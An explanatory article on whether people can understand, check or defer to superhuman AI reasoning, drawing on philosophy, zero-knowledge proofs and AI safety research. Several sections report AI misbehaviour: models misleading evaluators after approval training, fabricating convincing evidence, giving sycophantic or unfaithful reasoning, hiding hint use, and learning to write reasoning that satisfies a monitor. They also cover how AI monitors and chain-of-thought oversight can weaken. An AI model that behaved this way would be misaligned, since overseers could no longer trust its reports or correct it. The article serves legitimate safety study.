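# Human understanding of superhuman AI reasoning and the risk of deferring without comprehension

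## What it means to understand, to check and to defer

Human understanding of superhuman AI reasoning is a subject in AI safety and governance that concerns people who must act on an AI system's argument, proof or plan without being able to follow it. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at the task in question, though not necessarily at everything. For example, a mathematician may have to decide whether to build on a proof when each step looks sound but she doesn't understand the idea behind it. A chief executive may have to decide by Friday whether to follow an AI's recommendation to release a product, when nobody on the staff could have written the analysis supporting it.

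In November 2026 the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that AI had settled what she calls the two big open problems in optimization. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI system may therefore be good at both finding truths and persuading people, so someone who is convinced by its answer has to work out whether the answer is true or merely persuasive.

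Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this inference may no longer hold for decisions about advanced AI. Developers face pressure to move fast, which leaves less time for scrutiny. AI can also write safety cases, and the text may be coherent even if no person understands the system it describes. An auditor then learns very little from a signature, because the signatory may have followed the reasons, confirmed the conclusion by some test, or simply trusted the author.

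### Understanding

The philosopher Catherine Elgin, in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, defines understanding a topic as endorsing, on reflection, a systematic network of commitments about it. The network must rest on fact, respond to evidence and allow "non-trivial inference, argument, and perhaps action". Someone who could only recite an AI's report from memory would fail the last condition. Henk de Regt (2018), reviewing Elgin's book *True Enough* under the same title, reads her as treating understanding as a kind of skill, in her words "an adeptness in using the information one has".

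On Elgin's account, understanding can be incomplete and even partly false. Astronomers who calculate the motion of the planets may treat each planet as a point with mass and no size, which is false but harmless. Elgin (2022) calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that people ought to make them, because too much information hides the patterns that understanding depends on. An official with a simplified picture of an AI system may therefore understand the system well enough, provided the picture is true enough for the decision.

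De Regt finds Elgin's account vague about truth, though. She wants understanding to answer to the facts, but elsewhere she accepts a representation, true or false, if it belongs to a well-balanced overall account. This vagueness is a problem when the author is a fluent AI, which can easily produce an account whose parts fit together. Barrett and colleagues, who build on Elgin, warn that over-polished safety cases and after-the-fact rationalisations can be highly coherent.

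Alison Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, offers an account that is easier to turn into a test. Her subject is narrower than Elgin's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding a subject matter from understanding why something is so, and Hills writes about the latter, for moral claims in particular. One of her examples is the judgement that a rise in sales tax is unjust because it takes a higher rate from the worse off than from the better off. A person who understands why the rise is unjust makes that judgement, takes the right thing to be the reason, and can to at least some extent:

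1. follow someone else's explanation of why the rise is unjust;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that the rise is unjust, given how it falls on the worse off;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, say a flat charge on every household;
5. supply the reason, given only that the rise is unjust;
6. supply the reason in the similar case, given only the verdict on it.

Reading an AI's explanation exercises the first of Hills's abilities, and a reader may not notice that they haven't exercised the others. The fourth and sixth are harder to fake because the reader can't copy the answer from the explanation. Anyone judging an AI's work also needs to be able to spot errors, which Hills does not list. Barrett and colleagues add this ability, asking that a decision-maker be able to generate plausible objections to a safety case. Together, these accounts give a working definition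 of understanding as grasping why a claim holds well enough to explain it, apply it to a changed case and spot errors in it.

Hills adds that nobody can understand why something is so if it is not so. An expert convinced by a flawed proof does not understand why the theorem holds, however clear the proof seems. She also holds that people can be wrong about whether they understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil showing that feeling one understands is poor evidence that one does, since people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle but are badly mistaken.

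Some philosophers doubt that these abilities are unique to understanding. Emily Sullivan points out that knowledge takes ability too, since a person who knows that a traffic light is red must be able to notice when it changes. Her objection concerns whether understanding is a different kind of mental state from knowledge, but the practical test applies either way. An executive who cannot say how well a safety argument would hold up if the product went to different users is badly placed to approve it.

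### Verification and deference

Verification means establishing by any method that a claim is correct, whether or not anyone understands why. Deference means accepting a claim or plan because of who or what produced it, not because one has followed the reasons. Either can occur without the other, and neither requires understanding.

A person can verify a claim without understanding why it is true, understand it without verifying it, do both, or do neither. A cook who sprinkles lemon juice on half of a sliced apple and sees only the other half turn brown has verified that the juice works, but she may have no idea why. A householder works out from what she knows of electrics that an overloaded cable burned her house down. She is right, and she could warn a neighbour with the same wiring, but she never confirms it because the fire destroyed the evidence. The owner of a dead tumble-dryer who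 sees the plug on the floor, pushes it in and hears the drum turn has both understood the fault and verified it. A traveller who believes a station clerk about the time of the next train has done neither, and is behaving sensibly.

The householder's case is the one philosophers dispute. Hills defends it with the example of a reader whose only source on Pol Pot is a textbook full of errors, which happens to be right that he caused millions of deaths. Hills argues that the reader cannot know from this source that Pol Pot was evil, but can understand why he was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers hold that understanding needs as sound a source as knowledge does. It is safer for someone about to act on an AI's argument to require both understanding and knowledge, because a good persuader will supply an explanation that would be illuminating if it were true.

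A person can also be told a claim and the correct reason for it and still not understand it. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a person learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She knows the right cause, but she would keep asking questions until she saw how it produces the effect. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can pass on understanding by telling someone something. Myles Burnyeat thought that understanding does not transfer in the way knowledge does. Hills's explanation is that understanding is a skill, and nobody acquires a skill by hearing about it. Stephen Grimm offers the counterexample of a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic", which seems to convey full understanding in one word.

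Grimm's case works because the listener already knows how traffic affects arrival times. Defenders of transmission agree that the hearer must already have the right concepts. When an AI's argument rests on concepts its audience lacks, asking the AI to explain itself may not help.

People who can neither understand nor check a claim must defer or decline to act, and some deference is better grounded than others. Barrett and colleagues let a decision-maker rely on a part of a safety case that she cannot reconstruct, provided that she understands its role in the case and has defensible grounds to trust those who produced it. In their example, a reviewer cannot follow one evaluation but can predict what would happen if it were wrong, and they consider her position defensible. Deference is therefore *warranted* when the person can state defensible grounds for it and can say what follows if the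 trusted source is wrong. The traveller meets both conditions, because clerks have the timetable in front of them and a mistake would mean an hour's wait. Philosophers of expertise have written a good deal on the harder question of which grounds are good enough when the source is far more capable than the person trusting it.

Hills thinks that some questions call for more than a reliable source. One should simply believe an adviser with good credentials about how much a rise in sales tax will bring in, but ask for her reasons if she says the rise is wrong. Hills imagines someone whose gravely ill friend asks for help to die, and who does whatever a trusted priest says. That person may know and do the right thing, but has not responded to the reasons that make it right. Hills allows exceptions for children who are still learning and for people who lack the experience to judge. On her view,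 readers of an AI's policy paper should treat its revenue estimate differently from its claim that a policy is unjust, even when both appear in the same paragraph.

### A proof that explains nothing

In computer science, zero-knowledge proofs cleanly separate verification from understanding. A prover convinces a verifier through a dialogue that a statement is true, and conveys nothing beyond its truth. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in a paper that appeared in 1985.

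Columbia University's handout *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* gives a version with two balls. Peggy, the prover, has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Victor, the verifier, is colour-blind, so the balls look the same to him. He holds one in each hand, shows them to Peggy and puts both hands behind his back, where he randomly either swaps the balls or leaves them as they were. Then he brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them.

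If the balls differ in colour, Peggy looks and answers correctly every time. Otherwise she must guess, with a probability of 1/2 of being right in each round. The swaps are independent, so the probability that a guesser is right in all *n* rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty.

That is the chance that a guesser passes, but the chance that Peggy was guessing also depends on what Victor believed beforehand. If he started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the balls were identical, twenty correct answers multiply the odds that they differ by 2²⁰, to roughly 1,050 to 1 in favour of a difference. If he started out more doubtful, he could ask for more rounds.

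Victor ends up convinced that the balls differ, but he still cannot see how. He does not know which ball is red, and he could not match a third ball to either of them. A friend who watches a video of the session cannot even conclude that the balls differ, because Peggy and Victor could have agreed on the swaps in advance. The friend, like anyone else who hears about the result from Victor, has to defer to him on a claim that he verified himself.

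The method works because Victor chose the test and could detect guessing. He made each choice at random and out of Peggy's sight, and he knew the right answer. If he had swapped the balls in every round, she could have learned the pattern without seeing any colour. If he had lost track of whether he had swapped them, he could not have scored her replies. The Weizmann Institute's *Showing without Telling* describes a variant with coloured cards by the computer scientist Oded Goldreich, and mentions that a device that measures wavelength could be used instead. The device would also settle the question, but Victor would then be relying on whoever built it.

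The idea extends from balls and cards to mathematical proofs. Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to build zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in the class NP, roughly those for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The class includes formal proofs of reasonable length. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes a zero-knowledge protocol that leaves the verifier all but certain that the theorem holds and that the prover has a proof, "while providing not a single additional bit of information about the proof". Mathematicians could in principle accept a theorem beyond reasonable doubt without learning anything about why it holds.

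Most AI output does not come with a test like Victor's. An executive reading an AI's five-year plan can ask as many questions about it as she likes, but she does not already know the right answers, so a plausible wrong reply looks to her like a good one.

### The argument and the process behind it

Victor was ignorant in two ways that are easy to confuse. Peggy gave him no argument, and he could not observe what happened in her eyes and brain. Someone using an AI can likewise fail to understand two things. One is the argument on the page, meaning the steps of the proof or the reasons for the plan. The other is the computation inside the model that produced those words.

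A student can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without knowing anything about how Euclid found it. Conversely, a programmer who knows exactly how a chess program searches and scores positions may be unable to say why the move it picked is good.

The process that produced an output matters more when a person defers to the output than when they check it. Someone who checks every step of a proof can ignore how it was produced, because a valid proof from a dishonest author is still valid. A person who defers relies on the process to produce true claims and not to hide inconvenient ones. Accepting a plan mostly means deferring, because a reader can confirm every fact in the plan and still miss a better option that the model considered and left out.

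Many models write text while they work towards an answer, known as visible reasoning or chain of thought. This text is a further argument rather than a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how far the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer, and a reader cannot establish faithfulness by finding the stated reasons good.

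## Why a stronger reasoner's arguments outgrow its audience

As an AI system improves, its arguments can become harder for people to follow. It can produce longer arguments, use concepts that few people have learned, write faster than anyone can read, and solve more of a problem without writing down its reasoning. These problems need different remedies. A second reader helps with a long proof but can do little if neither reader knows the concepts, and nobody can check reasoning that the system hasn't written down.

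### Length

Suppose a reader judges each step of a proof correctly with probability *p*. If her slips are independent, she judges all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99.9%, she gets through 100 steps without a slip 90% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about 0.005% of the time. To have a 95% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a slip, she could slip on average only once in about 195,000 steps.

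This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that nobody else reads the proof. A second, independent reader would slip on the same step as the first only once in a million steps, so if the two compared notes and settled every disagreement correctly, they would get all 10,000 right with probability 99%. But real readers have similar training and find the same passages difficult. If the second reader repeats just one in ten of the first reader's slips, that probability falls to 37%.

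The chance of catching a mistake differs from the chance of reading a whole proof without error. If a proof has one flawed step, a reader who judges 99.9% of steps correctly will miss it only once in a thousand readings, however long the proof is. But a longer proof has more places for flaws and produces more false alarms. Over 10,000 sound steps, she will wrongly question about ten, and after investigating several and finding nothing wrong, she may stop investigating. Her accuracy on flawed steps is probably also below 99.9%, since a fluent author's mistakes look much like the correct steps around them.

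Some statements have only long proofs, so even a capable author cannot always keep an argument short. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no computer program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. If a program could calculate a limit on the length of each statement's shortest proof, another program could try every proof up to that length and settle the question. So no program can calculate such a limit, and a one-line statement may have a shortest proof that would fill a library. People mostly find theorems whose proofs a person can manage. A system that can keep track of more steps can reach theorems beyond those, and their proofs may be long however well it writes.

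### Unfamiliar concepts

Mathematicians and engineers shorten long arguments by inventing concepts, but this only helps readers who have learned them. In a theory with twenty layers of definitions, where each new concept is defined using the previous one twice, a sentence that mentions the newest concept once expands into 2²⁰, or about a million, mentions of the original one. A newcomer cannot understand the short version, and the expanded version is too long to finish.

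Her other option is to learn the prerequisites. If the new term depends on three others she does not know, each of those depends on three more, and so on for five levels, she may have 363 terms to learn. At twenty minutes each, that takes 121 hours, or about three working weeks, before she can start on the argument. Prerequisites usually overlap, which shortens the list, but some concepts take much longer than twenty minutes.

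Specialists rarely notice how much they had to learn to follow their field, because they learned it gradually, picking up new terms about as fast as colleagues coined them. An AI system that did ten years of conceptual work in a month would put the leading experts in the position of first-year students, with no textbook yet written. Bad technical writing by the system would make the work harder to follow, but even with good writing the experts would have a lot to learn.

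Unfamiliar concepts also make errors harder to spot. Suppose an AI's plan for a power grid includes a proof that the grid will be stable, but defines stability in a way that ignores blackouts shorter than an hour. An engineer could confirm every step of the proof and still approve a grid that fails every evening. She would catch the problem only if she understood the concept well enough to compare it with what her customers need.

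### Volume and speed

Even when each argument is short and uses familiar terms, there may be too many for people to read. Suppose an AI system writes a twenty-page report every hour, day and night, for a total of 3,360 pages a week. A specialist who reads five technical pages an hour for thirty hours a week gets through 150. An organisation would need 23 specialists to keep up with one copy of the system and 224 for ten copies.

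Most organisations would read a sample instead. Sampling is good for estimating how common flaws are, but it can easily miss a rare one. Eight specialists could read 60 of the week's 168 reports, chosen at random. If six reports contained a serious flaw, the specialists would miss all six about one week in fifteen. If only one did, they would miss it nearly two weeks in three. These figures assume that they recognise every serious flaw they read.

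Organisations can also have one AI review another's work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this as common practice for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A language model reviews the agent's actions, its visible reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. The people in charge then defer to one AI system about the work of another.

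### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Visible reasoning could offset some of these problems by showing people how a model is approaching a task. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in the method alongside other methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

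Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the model's reasoning and answer change as they should. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two early examples. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that the models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answer may not have depended on the written reasoning, although a model might also have noticed the inserted error and recovered.

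Other experiments plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test of this kind by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A person reading it would therefore have learned about most attempts to mislead the model but almost never about useful help, and the second omission is more serious for someone judging whether the model can solve such puzzles unaided.

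DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current models. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study that found three reasoning models of that generation, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. That study used only one kind of hint, which appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might behave better without them, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with nothing added. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length did better in this study too but were still not entirely faithful.

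All these tests use what a model wrote as evidence of what happened inside it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* includes Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works internally. A model could pass with consistent outputs that leave out something important.

A model may also solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Language models do a limited amount of sequential computation for each piece of text they produce, so on hard problems they use the text as working memory. A stronger model can do more computation between one word and the next, so it needs to write less down. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that visible reasoning could become less useful for monitoring if developers change their training methods or data, or even just keep scaling up.

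Recent models fit the pattern. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release, report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

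Developers can also damage a model's visible reasoning through training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) collects several such concerns. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor accepts without changing its behaviour. The same may happen if the reasoning accidentally leaks into what a grader sees. Even when the grader sees only the final answer, habits that are rewarded in the answer may carry over into the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

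### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers are also trying to read the unwritten part of a model's reasoning directly. As a model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a model and train them together. The first turns an activation into a description in ordinary language, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain information about it.

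Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but had not mentioned it. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. A description could therefore help the second copy and still mislead a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because of concern that written reasoning is becoming a weaker check.

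A full account of how a large model works looks further off. Lindsey's team has moved from that goal to research with more immediate uses, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team had done a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He thinks researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Some of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unintelligible. In a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

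Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, people could study a model's parts directly. But they would still have to work out how a very large number of neurons combined to produce one decision, and that explanation might be too long to check.

### When unfaithful reasons matter

The fewer steps of an argument a reader can check, the more she needs the stated reasons to be faithful. Suppose a bank asks a model whether to lend to a small firm. The model recommends the loan and cites the firm's healthy cash flow, but the deciding factor was a note in the file that the branch manager likes the owner. A credit officer who works through the accounts herself can turn down a bad loan regardless of what swayed the model. An officer who approves the loan because the reasoning looks careful is relying on a process she has misidentified. She will also be wrong about the next case,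 because she expects the model's recommendation to depend on cash flow when it depends on the manager's notes.

### What a simpler explanation leaves out

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation cannot always make a complicated system simple without distorting it, for one precise meaning of "explanation". Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* that assigns an output to every input, and an explanation as another function *g* that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to interpret. He measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

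Rao's theorem is that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input. If *g* matched *f* everywhere, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be no more complex than *g*, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation will contain at least one error. An explanation of a medical system could be far simpler than the system and be wrong only about one hypothetical patient who will never exist. Elgin's felicitous falsehoods are simplifications of this kind, and they can be good enough to act on.

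How much error a short explanation of a system must contain depends on how much pattern the system's answers have. Suppose a system answers yes or no for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts, and each answer was set by a coin toss. There are fewer than 2¹⁵¹ descriptions of at most 150 bits, or about nineteen characters of text. By a standard bound on coin tosses, each description has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁸⁴ of matching at least three quarters of the answers. The chance that any of them matches that many is therefore less than one in eight billion. If the answers instead followed a rule such as "yes whenever the first fact is true", a few words would describe all of them. Trained AI systems are somewhere between these two cases, and no theorem establishes where.

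Explaining one decision is easier than explaining the whole system. Rao shows that, at a given level of complexity, the best explanation of a system's behaviour near one input is at least as accurate in the worst case as the best explanation of its behaviour everywhere. A rejected loan applicant may therefore get an accurate explanation of her own case even if nobody can summarise the model. That explanation may fail for an applicant in very different circumstances, so it would give a regulator little understanding of the model.

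Rao's result concerns explanations of the system, not of the arguments it writes. A very complicated model can still produce a simple, correct proof that a student can follow. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims more broadly that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. Rao's theorem lends some support to the first claim if an explanation has to be much simpler than the system. The second depends on what people can learn, which this kind of mathematics does not settle.

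### Agreeing without understanding

Two parties can reach agreement without either explaining much. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem about honest people who reason perfectly with probabilities and share a prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. If each knows the other's opinion on a question, knows that the other knows, and so on, their opinions must be the same. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how long two such people would have to talk to reach agreement. He expected that it might take absurdly long.

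Two people can reach approximate agreement in a fairly short conversation. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of the probability of some event. They want to end up within ε of each other, with a chance of failure of at most δ. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob combines it with what he knows. If the probability that his new estimate is still more than ε from hers is at least δ, then its mean squared error is lower than hers by at least δε². This error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so they can stay apart for at most 1/(δε²) messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages.

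The formula does not depend on how much Alice knows. Even if she were a superhuman AI with a large body of evidence that Bob had never seen, he would come to agree with her in the same number of messages, without learning the evidence. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. When she tells him her figure, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. On these assumptions, Bob is right to defer almost completely.

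The assumptions are demanding, however. Alice has to be honest, and both have to do an enormous amount of calculation. Aaronson offers a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1, and he says it is not practical. He also rejects the common prior as a way to understand disagreement, since people do not start life with identical beliefs that experience then updates. An AI and its user have even less reason to start with the same beliefs.

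Alice and Bob can also agree and both be wrong. Aaronson measures only how close their estimates are to each other, and a badly mistaken shared prior could mislead both. If they instead wanted to compute a typical function of their combined knowledge, they would have to exchange about as many bits as each started with. People can therefore come to agree with an AI quickly, and their agreement is not evidence that they have understood it.

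### What people could understand with unlimited time

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no explanation is permanently beyond human reach. Any general-purpose computer can run any program another can, given enough time and memory, so a faster machine does not perform a different kind of computation. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way and can create and understand any explanation. A superhuman mind could be faster and remember more, but he thinks people can make up the difference with writing, computers and other tools. In his view, claiming that a mind could have explanations humans could never grasp is appealing to something like the supernatural.

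Greater capability could narrow the gap between an AI's reasoning and what people understand in some areas, if developers trained systems to explain well and readers took the time to learn. Calculus challenged the best mathematicians in seventeenth-century Europe, and teenagers now learn it at school because later mathematicians found better definitions and ways to teach it. A stronger AI might do the same for its own discoveries. It could look for a shorter proof, identify which concept a particular reader lacks, and try another example when the first one fails.

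But even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, they have limited time. A scholar from 1600 could probably have learned how a nuclear reactor works with good textbooks and several years of teaching, but a one-day tour of a plant would have taught him very little. Similarly, a chief executive with a decision due on Friday can't use an explanation that would take her four years to learn, and by the time she had learned it, the AI system might have produced many more.

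Memory is harder to extend than Deutsch's argument suggests. Notes and computers can store the parts of an argument, but to understand it a person must see how the parts fit together, and she can keep only a few in mind at once. If she asks an AI to keep track of the rest, she is relying on it for what she wanted to understand. She could also carry out every step of a long calculation correctly without knowing why the result came out as it did. Deutsch could reply that she has not found the right explanation yet. That may be true, but some facts may have no explanation much shorter than the calculation.

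People can follow some superhuman chess play but not all of it. Strong players can understand most of what a superhuman program does, even when a move surprises them at first. But computers have worked out every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some of those positions are wins that take hundreds of moves. Often the only known reason for a particular move is that an exhaustive search found it to work. A more intelligent player might find a pattern that everyone has missed, but there may not be one.

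Outside games, the complexity of a good solution may have no obvious limit. Some tasks limit it because the solution works only if people can understand it. A city is badly designed if its residents can't find their way around, so even a superhuman planner would have reason to make the streets easy to follow. A treatment for ageing has no such constraint. It might work through thousands of small interactions in the body that no simple theory captures, and patients would benefit just as much if no doctor understood why.

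## How approval training produces convincing errors, and how people respond to them

People could test a treatment for ageing by seeing who lives longer, but many questions have no such test. Developers train AI systems to answer these questions partly by asking people which answers they prefer. The systems learn to produce answers that people accept, including wrong answers whose errors people don't notice.

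### Rewarding what a rater accepts

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People called raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second AI model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that it writes higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

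Developers use a reward model because it would cost too much to ask people about every answer the system tries during training.

None of these steps directly checks whether an answer is correct. If a rater can recognise correct answers, she will mostly prefer them, and training will make the model more accurate. If she can't, a wrong answer that sounds right gets as much reward as a correct one. It may get more if the correct answer is hard to follow or unwelcome.

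Approval training can produce convincing errors even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The model generates different answers, and training makes it more likely to write answers like those that scored well. If raters tend to trust answers that contain statistics, the model will write more statistics, and it may invent some of them.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. A reviewer accepts all the right answers and catches 15 of the wrong ones, so 5 of the 85 answers she accepts are wrong, or 6%. Training for approval then teaches the system to hide its errors. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but she catches only 5. She now accepts 95 answers, and 15 of them are wrong, or 16%.

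Training could instead have raised her approval rate by correcting 10 of the 15 errors she used to catch. Her records would be the same in both cases, with 95 answers accepted and 5 rejected, but here only 5 of the accepted answers would be wrong. To tell the cases apart, she would need another way to find the errors she misses, such as waiting to see how the answers turn out. She could also add known errors to the answers she reviews and count how many she catches, though errors made up by a colleague may be easier to spot than the system's own.

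A more accurate system can leave her worse off too. If a later version gets 90 answers right and she catches only one of its ten errors, she accepts 99 answers, and 9 of them (9%) are wrong. With the original system, which made twice as many mistakes, only 6% of the answers she accepted were wrong. The same could happen to people reviewing AI-written safety research.

### How training magnifies a small bias

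Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can magnify a bias in raters' choices. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, even false ones. In the standard reward model, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the odds that a rater prefers it are *e*ᵈ to 1. Ideal training then multiplies each answer's probability by *e*ᵝʳ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push for reward.

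For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers before training. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5ᵝ. With β at 1, the model agrees 39% of the time. With β at 5, it agrees 76% of the time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time instead, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to about 5%.

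Approval training makes a model more truthful on questions where raters prefer the truth. It changes little when the model already almost always corrects the user, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and that these differences in score shifted the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

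Raters seem to favor agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that people couldn't rely on it.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model trained on approval may have learned that people mostly challenge wrong answers. If an overseer tests a correct answer by asking the model to reconsider, the model may therefore abandon it. When the model changes its answer, the overseer can't tell from its behavior whether the first answer was wrong or the model gave up a correct one because she questioned it.

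### An influential experiment and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary approval training makes models more misleading. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on such answers and one that imitated the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

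They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per question and could write tests and run the code.

Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but the answers were hardly more accurate. For the questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

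After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the program written after training passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written before training failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

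*The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the experiment as evidence that a flawed reward can change a model's behaviour abruptly. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the reward models never received the passage that a question was about, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The question-answering model received a shortened passage, which in 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write persuasive arguments.

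Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the three setups, the questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the passages they needed and switched to a newer model that could read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but unlike in the original setup, it did not fall as the reward rose. So the original result seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

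They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. That model's training also cut off part of the problem in about a third of cases. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

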